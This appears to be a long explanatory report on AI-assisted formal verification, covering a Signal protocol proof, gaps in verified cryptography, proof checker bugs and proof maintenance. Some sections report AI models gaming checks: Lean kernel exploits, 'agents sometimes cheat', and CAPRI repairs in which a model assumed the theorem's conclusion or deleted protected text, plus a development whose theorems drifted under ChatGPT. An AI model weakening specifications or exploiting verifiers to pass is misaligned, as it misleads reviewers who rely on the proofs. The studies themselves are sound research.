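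The code comes from libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof doesn't cover all of libsignal, only a small test program that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. The researchers compiled this program for Linux on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design found in most phones.

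Two parts of the protocol matter most. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys. In simplified form, each side holds a chain key c, and a one-way function H turns it into a key m for the next message and a new chain key:

m₁ = H(c₁, "message"), c₂ = H(c₁, "chain")

The program then deletes c₁. An attacker who breaks into the phone and steals c₅ can compute c₆ and all later keys in the chain, but can't run H backwards to get c₄, so earlier messages stay secret. To protect later messages, the two phones regularly exchange new random values and mix them into the chain. The attacker then can't compute the new keys, unless they still have access to the phone. The Triple Ratchet adds an exchange designed to resist quantum computers.

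According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proved properties include confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises. The protocol itself limits these properties. For example, PQXDH's confidentiality is meant to withstand a future quantum computer, but its authentication still depends on a classical assumption that such a computer could break.

The proof has two layers. The upper layer shows that the protocol, as described in Lean, has the security properties. The lower layer shows that the compiled program does what that description requires. For secrecy, the description must tightly restrict what the program can send. If it allowed any number in some field of a message, a program that put the secret key there would satisfy it.

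### Who did what in the four weeks

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, people set the project's scope and wrote instructions for several kinds of agent, including specification writers, proof workers and coordinators. The agents then defined in Lean how AArch64 instructions, registers, memory, system calls and Linux processes work. Next, people and models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on Google's model Gemini 4 Carbon wrote the proofs. Finally, agents audited the result and selected about one percent of the codebase for people to check.

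Reports of the proof's length differ. The summary in Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement mentions over three million lines, while ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) gives over six million and Libnanews about 6.5 million. The last figure is the best supported, because Tom's Hardware breaks it down into 1.2 million lines for the protocol and 5.3 million for the compiled program. By that count, linking the machine code to the protocol took more than four times as many lines as proving the protocol secure. The three million may be an earlier or narrower count.

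All of this depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that Lean can't check against reality. They amount to only 0.4% of the proof, but a person reading 100 lines an hour would need six and a half working weeks to get through them. The machine description deserves particular attention because the xv6 researchers found a bug in a RISC-V model that others had used for years, and DeepMind's agents wrote a new model within a four-week project.

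The trusted base also includes the basic cryptographic operations. For multiplying points on an elliptic curve, for example, the proof assumes a contract that states what the operation returns and what an attacker can't work out from the result. The libsignal code that does the multiplication isn't checked. If that code broke the contract, the theorem would still be valid, but Signal could be insecure. Other proofs can justify some of these assumptions. The system that verified ChaCha20 also produced a source-level proof of curve25519-dalek, the library Signal uses for elliptic curves. But that proof supports the Signal theorem only if it establishes the same property the theorem assumes.

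The four weeks are not a fair estimate for an unfamiliar program. Earlier formal verification by the Signal Foundation sped up the work, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. Google hasn't disclosed what the project cost.

### Two old bugs and the outside reaction

The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the code they verified. To test whether their theorems could detect a real one, they reintroduced two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure, ETV Bharat reports. This is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents gave up too early.

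Two bugs are still a small test. Specifications strong enough to expose only one bug in four would expose both about one time in sixteen. The researchers also knew about both bugs beforehand, which could have influenced what they specified. In a better test, outsiders would plant bugs after the team had frozen its specifications.

Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, welcomed the result and said earlier verification had focused on smaller portions of the code. Some press reports overstated the result. The proof concerns a test program built on Signal's own library, but ETV Bharat's headline credits the project with proving that WhatsApp's encryption works. Tom's Hardware points out that another app may follow the same protocol without offering full privacy, and that the proof wouldn't detect a version of Signal modified to copy messages before encrypting them.

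Specialists have made a sharper version of this complaint about verified cryptography in general. In February 2026, the security consultancy Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in three libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptographic code, along with *Verification Theatre*, a paper about the pattern behind them. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), Cryspen responded by closing the consultancy's proposed fixes and accusing it of bad faith. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, and Cryspen published its own reply on the strengths and limits of formal verification. But the criticism would apply to any project whose users assume that "verified" covers the whole library.

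### Signal Shot: proving the source code

Another group had already begun to verify Signal's Rust source code rather than its compiled programs. Their public Lean project, Signal Shot, started in April 2026. Its participants include the Beneficial AI Foundation, the developers of Lean, and researchers from universities and from companies including Cryspen. They translate the Rust code into Lean with Aeneas, the tool that SymCrypt's team uses.

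Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, gives an example from curve25519-dalek. The library calculates with numbers modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which are too large for one register, so it splits each number into five parts:

x = x₀ + 2⁵¹x₁ + 2¹⁰²x₂ + 2¹⁵³x₃ + 2²⁰⁴x₄

After some calculations, the parts grow too large, and a function must shrink them without changing the value modulo p. If x₄ exceeds 51 bits, the excess e represents e × 2²⁵⁵. Because 2²⁵⁵ = p + 19, this equals ep + 19e, which is equivalent to 19e modulo p. The function can therefore remove e from the top part and add 19e to the bottom one.

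Such code is written for speed, which makes it hard to recognise as correct. The theorem about it is much easier to read. It requires the output to equal the input modulo p, each of the five parts to stay below a fixed limit, and the whole output to stay below another. In Signal Shot, people write theorems like this one and agents can write the proofs. Lean checks the proofs, and people then review whether they are readable, fast to check and easy to maintain. People are unlikely to review 5.3 million lines about machine instructions in this way.

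The plan has three stages. In the first, one group proves that the protocols are secure as designed, while another proves that individual functions in libsignal and related libraries are correct. The second stage connects the two sets of proofs, and the third extends the result to session management and to protocols that work together. On 20 April, the project was still in the first stage and was asking volunteers to fill in missing specifications and proofs. AlphaProof Code has since made the connection planned for the second stage, though only for its test program.

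Signal Shot's tools also address the complaint about the word "verified". They show which functions have specifications and proofs, and list every assumption and unfinished proof with a reason for each, so users can see how much of a library is verified and which parts.

### Breadth, depth and readability

The three projects prove different things, so the length of a proof says little about how much security it provides:

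| | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code | Signal Shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The program exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion | Messages stay confidential and authentic, including around certain compromises | Functions return the right results and protocols are secure; the link between them comes later |
| Code | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | One test program for one-to-one messaging | libsignal and related Rust libraries |
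| Length of proof | About 180 million lines | About 6.5 million lines | Unfinished in April 2026 |
| Environment | One thread on modelled RISC-V and Linux, inputs under 64 MB | Modelled AArch64 and Linux | The Lean translation of the source code |
| Trusted base | Rocq, the machine model and the theorem for each fuzz target | Lean, about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, and cryptographic assumptions | Lean, Aeneas, the Rust compiler, the specifications and cryptographic assumptions |

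For code that reads untrusted files, such as an image decoder, the no-crash theorem rules out the most common way of taking over a computer, and developers need to add almost nothing to get it. The theorem would be nearly useless for a messaging protocol, because a program that sent every message unencrypted would still satisfy it. Signal Shot has proved less so far, but its proofs aren't tied to one processor. They also assume the compiler is correct, which is reasonable for code that developers recompile often.

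### From proof length to a million lines of code

The proofs for SymCrypt have about 7.5 lines for each line of Rust. At that rate, a million lines of source code would need 7.5 million lines of proof, not much more than AlphaProof Code wrote for one test program. Ho and colleagues estimate that verification cost a few dollars per line of Rust, so verifying a million lines would cost a few million dollars. These figures are probably too optimistic for ordinary software, because cryptographic code is unusually self-contained and has written standards.

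Machine-level proofs are much longer, but the ratio of proof to source code depends on how much code each entry point reaches. If the average entry point in Anthropic's project reached 1,000 lines of source code, 750,000 lines of proof would be 750 lines for each line of code. If it reached 10,000, the ratio would be 75. At those ratios, a million lines of code would need between 75 million and 750 million lines of proof. The 1,000 and 10,000 figures are only illustrations, but Claude has already written more than twice the lower total.

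Nobody has to read these proofs, so their length matters less than it did for seL4, but producing them still costs money. At ten tokens a line, 180 million lines would take 1.8 billion tokens, not counting failed attempts. That is about half of what FM-Agent used to examine its four systems. A computer also has to check every line. At 100 lines a second, again only an illustration, checking 750 million lines would take one processor core 87 days, or 100 cores less than a day.

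The best evidence about a single large codebase comes from source-level work. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the functions of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. Agents tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent had to approve the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, with about 613,000 lines of Lean. The proofs led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

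Those functions make up 16% of the code that the project wants to check. At the same rate, checking all of it would take about 3.8 million lines of Lean. But the agents have covered 35% of the built-in types and only 10% of the interpreter's core, where functions depend on each other more, so the remaining code may need longer proofs. The theorems describe the Lean copies, and only tests check that those copies match the real program.

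### Which costs a second project can avoid

Anyone proving a machine-level theorem must first describe the processor and operating system, and prove basic facts about how programs call functions and use memory. A second project on the same processor can reuse all of this. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic expects reusable proofs and better models to lower the cost considerably.

The size of the project suggests that these savings are limited. Suppose the 239 entry points shared 20 million of the 180 million lines. Each would still have needed about 670,000 lines of its own. Most of the lines would then be specific to particular programs, so reusing the machine model wouldn't make the next program's proof much shorter. The savings could be larger if the 180 million lines contain many near-identical proofs about the same standard functions, because later projects could write each proof once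 and share it.

In the Signal proof, the upper layer is the easiest to reuse. A proof for an x86 version of the same test program could keep the 1.2 million lines about the protocol, but would have to replace most of the 5.3 million lines about the Arm version. A proof for a different implementation of the protocol could also reuse the upper layer if that implementation follows the same description.

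Specifications are the hardest part of a proof effort to reuse across unrelated programs. DeepMind's researchers, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, put most of their effort into specifications and found that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". It helped that cryptographers had studied and documented their protocol for years, but the researchers found that writing specifications against real code still stress-tested the published literature. Most of the code in a million-line program has no such literature, so its developers could reuse the machine model and the proof methods but would have to write the security rules themselves.

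## Checking what a proof leaves out

Anyone who relies on somebody else's proof has to work out what it proves, because developers use "formally verified" to describe whole programs, a few functions, and designs that a program may not follow exactly. Rereading the proof steps rarely helps, since the gaps are in the trusted base.

The best count of such gaps comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that store copies of data on several servers and keep them consistent using a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the shim layer, which is the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They found none in the protocols,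 although they spent more than eight months looking there too.

By contrast, a one-year sample of bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to work. A verified component can break a proved rule only if its code has a mistake and another mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. But those 12 bugs were just 2% of the 555 in the sample, so proving the protocols alone would have left nearly all the bugs in place. Of the 555, 70% were in storage and management tools.

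A reader can look for the gaps in six steps.

### Read the theorem

The first thing to check is which inputs the main theorem covers and what it promises. A recent version of the main theorem about lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of zlib, comes from Lean (2026) and amounts to this:

for every d with |d| ≤ m, decompress(compress(d), m) = d

Here m is the largest output the caller allows. The theorem covers only compressed data that the library itself produced, but an attacker can send data that no compressor produced. The theorem also doesn't require the data to shrink, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The project has proved other properties, but this theorem alone doesn't show that opening an untrusted file is safe.

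IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request only once, so it allowed a counter to rise by 2 if the network delivered "add 1" twice. The code did discard duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness left duplicates to the application. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

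The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi, which Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017, exploited a more harmful omission. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. Researchers had proved that nobody else learns this key, and that remained true during the attack. But the proofs didn't cover how the phone installs the key, which means starting to encrypt with it. The phone does this when the third message arrives, and it then numbers its packets from the beginning. In simplified form, it encrypts packet m by combining it with a stream of bits s that depends only on the key k and the packet number n:

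c = m ⊕ s(k, n)

If an attacker blocks the phone's reply, the access point sends the third message again. Vulnerable phones then reinstalled the key and restarted the packet numbering, so they encrypted two packets with the same stream. Combining the two encrypted packets cancels the stream and leaves m₁ ⊕ m₂, in which each bit is 1 if the matching bits of the original packets m₁ and m₂ differ. Anyone who can guess one packet can then read the other. To rule this out, the theorem would have had to guarantee that a device never reuses a packet number with the same key, even if messages get lost.

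A proof about a design also does not show that programmers implemented it correctly. Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, has a formal specification, but Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, describes bugs in implementations of it.

### List the assumptions

A proof that assumes A and concludes P establishes "if A, then P". It guarantees property P for the running system only if A is true where the system runs.

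Chapar guarantees that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause, such as the message that a reply answers. Its protocol assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. When Fonseca and colleagues duplicated an old packet, a server replaced a message with an earlier value, and a user saw the reply without the message. The developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee holds whenever communication behaves as the proof assumes, and they suggested ways to meet those assumptions.

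Verdi had a similar fault. Its shim layer assumed that a single read from the network returns a client's whole request, so the server crashed when a read returned only part of one.

Developers can turn each assumption on the list into a test. Fonseca and colleagues ran Verdi's shim layer without the verified code and simulated duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and other events that an operating system permits. Their toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it after finding most of those bugs, so it might catch a smaller share of unknown ones. Applying it takes little effort because the code at the boundary is typically only a few hundred lines long.

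### Identify the version and the binary

Cryspen's cryptographic library libcrux has special versions of some routines for Intel and Arm processors. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, the company's chief research scientist, admits to introducing a bug in fallback code that the Arm machines used for testing never ran (*The strengths and limits of formal verification*, 2026). This appears to be the bug that caused decryption failures in the quantum-resistant part of Signal's protocol, according to *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026).

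The reader needs to compare the exact source version, build options and processor that the proof covers with what is installed. A digest of the verified binary makes the comparison easy. A proof may cover less than its headline suggests. The Signal proof doesn't certify every Signal app, phone or configuration, as Libnanews points out, and the no-crash proofs for the OSS-Fuzz libraries cover only their RISC-V versions.

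### Find the unproved code around the proof

An auditor can find the unproved code that matters most by following an attacker's data from where it enters the program to the first function with a theorem. In Verdi, that path included unproved code that used spaces and line breaks to separate commands. A client could put a line break inside an argument, and the server would treat the text after it as another command. The verified protocol would then correctly copy that command, even though no client should have been able to send it.

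In lean-zip, the data passed through a ZIP-reading module that no theorems covered. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude fuzzed the library for about 19 hours. The experimenter had removed the theorems and documentation in case the agent gave up early when it learned the code was verified. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte ZIP file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the unverified module crashed the program by trying to reserve that much memory.

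Compilers have the same weakness. Csmith, a tool from 2011, generates random C programs and checks whether compilers handle them correctly. Fonseca and colleagues report that it found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in CompCert. It found none in CompCert's proved optimisation stages. The proof covered only what happened after an unverified front end had read and simplified the program, so an error in the front end could give the proved stages the wrong program to translate.

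Bhargavan's experience with HACL*, an older cryptographic library, suggests looking first at the unverified code. The library has 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt it to different platforms. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the adapter code, which is just over 1% of the total.

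### Check the machine model and the axioms

Csmith also exposed a mistake in CompCert's model of PowerPC processors. One instruction for reserving memory has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model set no such limit, so the compiler could produce an instruction with a number too large to fit. The assembler, the program that turns instructions into bytes, rejected it.

Axioms about processor instructions can be wrong too. libcrux's proofs for the signature scheme ML-DSA rely on axioms that describe Intel's AVX2 instructions, and Symbolic Software (2026) found that the one for a multiplication instruction was false. The code may still be correct, but a false axiom can contradict a true fact, which would let the prover accept even faulty code. Developers can guard against this by running the real instruction on many inputs and comparing the results with the axiom.

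The Lean runtime is also part of the trusted base. Fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow there, caused by the same simple arithmetic mistake as the binary-search bug. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. On a 64-bit machine, if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then copied a file of any length into them.

### Rebuild the proof

The last step is to rebuild the proof from a clean copy with all checks switched on, then give the tools an obviously false statement, such as 1 = 2, and make sure they reject it.

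IronFleet's build tool reported that every program had passed, even one that contained a false assertion. The solver supplied with it couldn't start because its library files were incompatible. The verifier printed its usual summary and then a warning that the solver had failed, but the build tool stopped reading after the summary.

A rebuild also relies on the proof checker, and in 2026 people using AI found several ways to make Lean's checker accept invalid proofs. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It contained no "sorry" but was wrong. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report on 28 July, according to their account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug made it possible to prove any statement. According to the release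 notes from Lean (2026), it worked even through comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

A second, independent checker makes an accidental error much less likely to slip through, but an attacker can design a proof that fools both. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda had a different bug from the first checker, and the proof exploited both.

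In September, Lean's developers fixed three more bugs that let false proofs pass. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them with the company's internal models. Lean (2026) notes that all three require deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten people who check only their own code. But agents sometimes cheat, so an agent's proof should count as untrusted input. One of the bugs also made nanoda accept a false proof. Another was in the Lean runtime, so it couldn't affect checkers that don't use that runtime. It therefore makes sense to run up-to-date versions of at least two checkers that share as little code as possible.

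### The dispute over libcrux

The main problem in libcrux was that the build skipped some of the proofs. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) reports that Cryspen advertised the library as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". After the first vulnerability reports, Bhargavan replied on 12 February that Cryspen had verified only part of libcrux and documented which part. Users also had to trust the compiler, the translation tools and the prover. Bhargavan argued that bugs in verified libraries usually turn up in the unverified parts, and that nobody had yet found one in libcrux's verified code.

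The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, reported three mistakes in the specifications and proofs for the key-exchange method ML-KEM. The simplest is in the specification of decompression, which expands a d-bit number x. The standard requires this result, rounded down:

(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

The specification had 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹, probably because somebody copied it from the compression formula just above. For d = 4 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 104. Symbolic Software exaggerates slightly in saying that the two formulas disagree on every input. For d = 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0.

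libcrux's running code uses the correct formula, so this mistake didn't harm users. But correct code can't meet a specification that demands a different result, so nobody could have completed a valid proof of this step. The mistake had been there since August 2024. It survived for 18 months because the build admitted the relevant module, which means that it accepted the module's proofs without checking them.

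Another specification added numbers in two incompatible representations. The third mistake was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit values always fit in a single bit. The build skipped the proofs in slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated job that enabled them. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed this module as fully verified, while a comment in the file described only a weaker check.

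Whether Bhargavan's statement was wrong depends on what "verified" means. If it means that somebody has checked a module's proofs, the statement was right but the status page was wrong. If it means whatever the status page lists as verified, the verified part did contain a false lemma, although the running code beside it was correct. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but a run with the default settings could pass without checking the false lemma.

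Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, eventually listed 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. This supports Bhargavan's point that most bugs lie outside the proofs. Some of the nine were also more dangerous than the four. In the related library hpke-rs, a 32-bit message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which would take about 50 days at 1,000 messages a second. The library then reused old message numbers with the same key, the same mistake that KRACK induced in phones.

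Cryspen fixed several of the problems. Its advisory of 12 February, reproduced in GCVE (2026), credits Kobeissi with two of the reports. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post firmly on Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Kobeissi found the same kinds of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, so they aren't unique to Cryspen. The projects differed in how clearly they stated what their proofs covered and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

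### Threats that a functional proof excludes

Even a complete proof that a program returns the right results normally leaves out several threats. Each has formal methods of its own, but they cover only part of the problem:

| Threat | What a separate proof can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and other side channels | The compiled program takes the same branches and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is | Leaks outside the model, such as power consumption |
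| Hardware faults | The program stays safe if the processor skips any one instruction | Whether an attacker can cause other faults |
| Poor random numbers | The generator's output is unpredictable if its starting value is | Whether the starting value is unpredictable |
| Denial of service | The program always finishes and stays within a memory limit | Whether the machine can spare that much memory |
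| Misconfiguration | An access policy never grants a forbidden permission | Whether that policy is the one in force |

Proofs about side channels should cover the compiled program, because a compiler can create a leak that isn't in the source code. Suppose a program has to select a if a secret bit s is 1, and b if it is 0. To avoid a branch that an attacker could time, the programmer writes

r = s × a + (1 − s) × b

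A compiler may recognise branch-free code as a choice between two values and replace it with a branch, since the result is the same. Bhargavan calls this a systematic problem, and Cryspen gives no formal guarantee against it in libcrux. Jasmin and Vale, two tools for verifying low-level cryptographic code, can rule out some kinds of side channel. But if they model leaks only through branches and memory addresses, they will miss a division instruction that takes longer for some numbers than for others.

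Random numbers are harder to check, because no proof about code can establish that a physical source is unpredictable. If a generator's starting value has only 32 unpredictable bits, the generator can produce at most 4.3 billion different keys, however long they are. An attacker who tries a million keys a second will find the right one within 72 minutes. The program that uses the key could still satisfy every theorem about its results.

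Even verified code can be vulnerable to denial of service. When a Verdi server rejoined the others after missing more than 500,000 requests, the leading server used a function that called itself once for each missing entry, ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. Fonseca and colleagues warn that the returning server could crash the others too and bring down the whole system. The function came from verified source code, but the proof didn't account for stack memory. IronFleet's developers, by contrast, had proved that their messages always fit into a network packet, so a specification can include resource limits if its writers think of them.

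### Attacking the proof

Chaliasos argues that formal verification creates a new security boundary, which reviewers should attack like any other. They should ask whether the specification omits an important property, whether the model leaves out a value that an attacker controls, and whether developers have connected the verified component to the rest of the system correctly. Chaliasos's company, zkSecurity, already does such reviews and is developing a more systematic method, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. But each question matches a failure in the cases above.

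Checking what a proof leaves out suits AI auditors because there is much less to read than in an ordinary audit. At ten tokens a line, the core specifications of SymCrypt are about 28,000 tokens, and the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proof are about 260,000. Both fit in a one-million-token context window. The proof covers far more code than a model can read at once, and the model can concentrate on the small part the proof can't check.

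An agent can test the specification by planting bugs in the code, as MutDafny does, and seeing whether it still verifies. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a similar tool that makes random edits. It needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function, to disable IronFleet's protection against duplicates without failing verification. An agent that understands what the protection is for might need far fewer. A simple test vector, such as decompressing 0 with d = 4, would have exposed libcrux's wrong constant.

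The agent can list each verified function's precondition and look for unproved code that breaks it. In wolfSSL, for example, a caller could pass an empty digest.

If a sabotaged program passes verification and then fails a test, the specification allows that behaviour, but somebody still has to decide whether it should. The seven-line change to IronFleet showed that the specification allowed duplicate requests, but the researchers and the developers never agreed on whether that was a bug.

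## Keeping proofs and audits valid as code changes

Even a proof without gaps covers only one version of the code. If a developer changes a line, the theorem still holds for the old program, but users now run the new one. A proof can also stop passing although the code hasn't changed, because a new release of the prover searches differently or rejects syntax the old one accepted.

Audits also go out of date, but no error message appears when they do. New code brings new bugs, and attackers with newer models may find bugs that an earlier audit missed. In Anthropic's test with known logic bugs, Mythos 5.2 found at least ten that Claude Opus 4.5 had missed, though it may have memorized some of them.

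### A seven-year-old proof that stopped passing

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada that comes with a verifier. AdaCore's *Proving Memory Operations* (2019) describes how Quentin Ochem, who works for the company, used it on a small piece of a device driver. The driver keeps confidential data in two secure areas of memory, a stack and a heap. When it moves their boundaries, it must erase whatever is no longer inside them and nothing else:

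data to erase = (old stack ∪ old heap) \ (new stack ∪ new heap)

Suppose the old stack occupies addresses 100 to 199 and the old heap 300 to 399. If the new stack occupies 150 to 249 and the new heap 300 to 349, the driver must erase 100 to 149 and 350 to 399.

Ochem wrote a library for such calculations in about 250 lines and less than a day. Fully proving it correct brought it to almost a thousand lines and took about a week and a half, because the prover needed help with steps that seem obvious to a person. For example, the library stores a set of addresses as an ordered list of ranges. Given that each range ends before the next begins, the prover couldn't deduce that the first range ends before the third begins, so Ochem had to write a lemma that spelled out the argument.

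Seven years later, the same code no longer passed the latest prover. Ochem, now AdaCore's chief product officer, estimates in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026) that repairing the proof by hand would have taken several days. Someone would have had to find the failing checks, retry them with longer time limits and add intermediate steps where necessary. After a short discussion of strategy, an AI agent repaired the proof in about an hour.

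Ochem then had the agent make the proof easier to check. The agent reduced the time limit from 600 seconds to 120 and the prover's effort setting from level 4 to level 2. This may help future maintenance more than the repair does, since a proof that barely finishes in time can fail after a small change in how the prover searches.

This case was favourable because the old proof recorded most of the reasoning, the agent could also read the 2019 article, and Ochem knew that the code was correct. It was reported by a company that sells SPARK tools. Ochem published the agent's changes but doesn't mention a separate check that the specification had stayed the same.

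A proof can still pass after a change that breaks the code. AdaCore's proof assumes that the functions reading the current boundaries from the hardware return the right values. If someone broke those functions, every proof would still pass, but the driver could erase the wrong memory.

### KVerus: proofs in a changing repository

A project under active development can't leave a proof alone for seven years, as Ochem could. The developers of Asterinas, an operating-system kernel written in Rust, use Verus to verify its memory-management module, CortenMM. *KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the module's verification code needed eight updates in six months to keep up with new versions of Verus. One release began to require an explicit argument that certain code terminates, so some older proofs failed even though the programs hadn't changed.

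KVerus uses a language model to write and repair proofs in such projects. It first collects the definitions that a function depends on, following references through the repository for up to three steps. It then looks for useful lemmas. Many lemmas have no comments, so the model writes a short description of each from its formal statement, and KVerus searches these descriptions. It also keeps a database of current Verus documentation, and developers can add changes that the documentation doesn't cover yet.

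When Verus rejects a proof, KVerus uses the error message to look up the relevant documentation. In one example, a function searches for one list inside another. Its precondition requires the first list to be no longer than the second, but Verus reported that subtracting one length from the other inside a loop might give a negative result. According to the documentation, Verus checks loops separately and doesn't carry the function's preconditions into them, so the model repeated the condition as a loop invariant. KVerus allows ten such repairs and instructs the model not to add assumptions or change preconditions or postconditions.

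Using Claude Sonnet 4.0, KVerus proved 183 of 359 tasks (51%) that depend on several files, while the same model given only the error messages proved 16. KVerus proved 80% of tasks contained in a single file. On the multi-file tasks, it did best on translated mathematics and proved 102 of 255 tasks (40%) from the two sets of systems code. Without the lemma search, its score on CortenMM fell from 52 to 7. Sonnet 4.0 is an old model, so a current one would probably do better.

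Liu and colleagues also tested KVerus on 313 single-file tasks under three 2025 releases of Verus. It proved 254 under the oldest, 217 under the next and 251 under the newest. AutoVerus, an earlier tool without up-to-date documentation, proved 234, 187 and 178. Current documentation helps, but both tools wrote new proofs for each release, so the test doesn't measure how well they would repair old ones.

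Asterinas's developers accepted KVerus's proofs for 23 functions and lemmas, which make up 21% of CortenMM's proof code. The KVerus team publishes its tool through the Asterinas project, so the developers weren't entirely independent judges. Only two of the 23 proofs concern code that runs, and the rest concern the mathematical model of the memory tables and the rules for locking them. An expert replaced one generated proof of more than 100 lines with a 34-line version, which should be easier to maintain.

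Some proofs failed because the specification was wrong. One rule let a process skip an empty part of the memory tables while locking a range, but it didn't stop the process from moving past the end of that range. A human expert added the missing conditions.

### Repairs that change the theorem

An agent repairing a proof can make it pass by weakening a theorem that people have already approved. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes such silent changes as the most concerning behaviour observed.

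In *CAPRI* (2026), Woodcock, Leite and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol twelve broken Isabelle proofs and ran 180 repair attempts in total. Isabelle accepted 144 repairs, but in six of them the model had changed text it wasn't allowed to touch. It had added the theorem's conclusion as an assumption in one case and deleted protected text around the proof in the other five.

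All six cases came from versions of the experiment in which the model could edit the whole file and retry after errors, where they made up about 9% of the 69 accepted results. When the model could return only the proof, it couldn't change the theorem, and it still repaired 29 of 36 proofs, compared with 31 of 36 when it could edit the whole file. The 9% is a rough figure because there were so few tasks, but the restriction seems to reduce the number of successful repairs only slightly.

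Small changes can also add up. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) describes using ChatGPT to develop proofs about a controller for two connected water tanks. Isabelle accepted the final version, which had no unfinished proofs, but 16 of the 100 original definitions and statements had changed materially. The main theorem now assumed three of the four requirements it was supposed to establish. Another change allowed the water to reach the brim, although the original required it to stay below.

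Some of the 16 changes were legitimate, such as supplying a definition that the first draft had left open. A developer had chosen which version to keep at each stage and had also missed the drift. Reviewers should therefore compare a theorem with the version that somebody last approved, because each change between drafts may look harmless.

Freezing the statements, as described earlier, prevents unauthorised changes but can also block necessary ones. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), about a verified program for reclaiming unused memory, reports that one proof strategy relied on an assumption that was too strong, and that the right repair was to replace the invariant. In such cases, the agent should propose the new invariant and let a person decide whether to adopt it.

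### SWE-Proof: fixing bugs with a proof attached

When developers change what a program is supposed to do, they also need a new specification. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can write one from a real bug report. It used SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 issues from open-source Python projects, each with a human-written fix and hidden tests.

For each issue, AI agents wrote a formal specification, proved that a version of the human fix met it, and checked that the original faulty code did not. To keep the proofs manageable, they replaced existing functions called by the fix with assumptions about what those functions do, and tested the assumptions on many inputs. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off parts of some histograms because it calculated the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the limits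 to enclose every original point and each of the four sides to touch at least one.

Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to fix all 500 issues. Where it used a verifier, the results are averages over three of them:

| What the model received | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% |
| The issue, a verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
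| The issue, a verifier and a correct specification | 95.1% |

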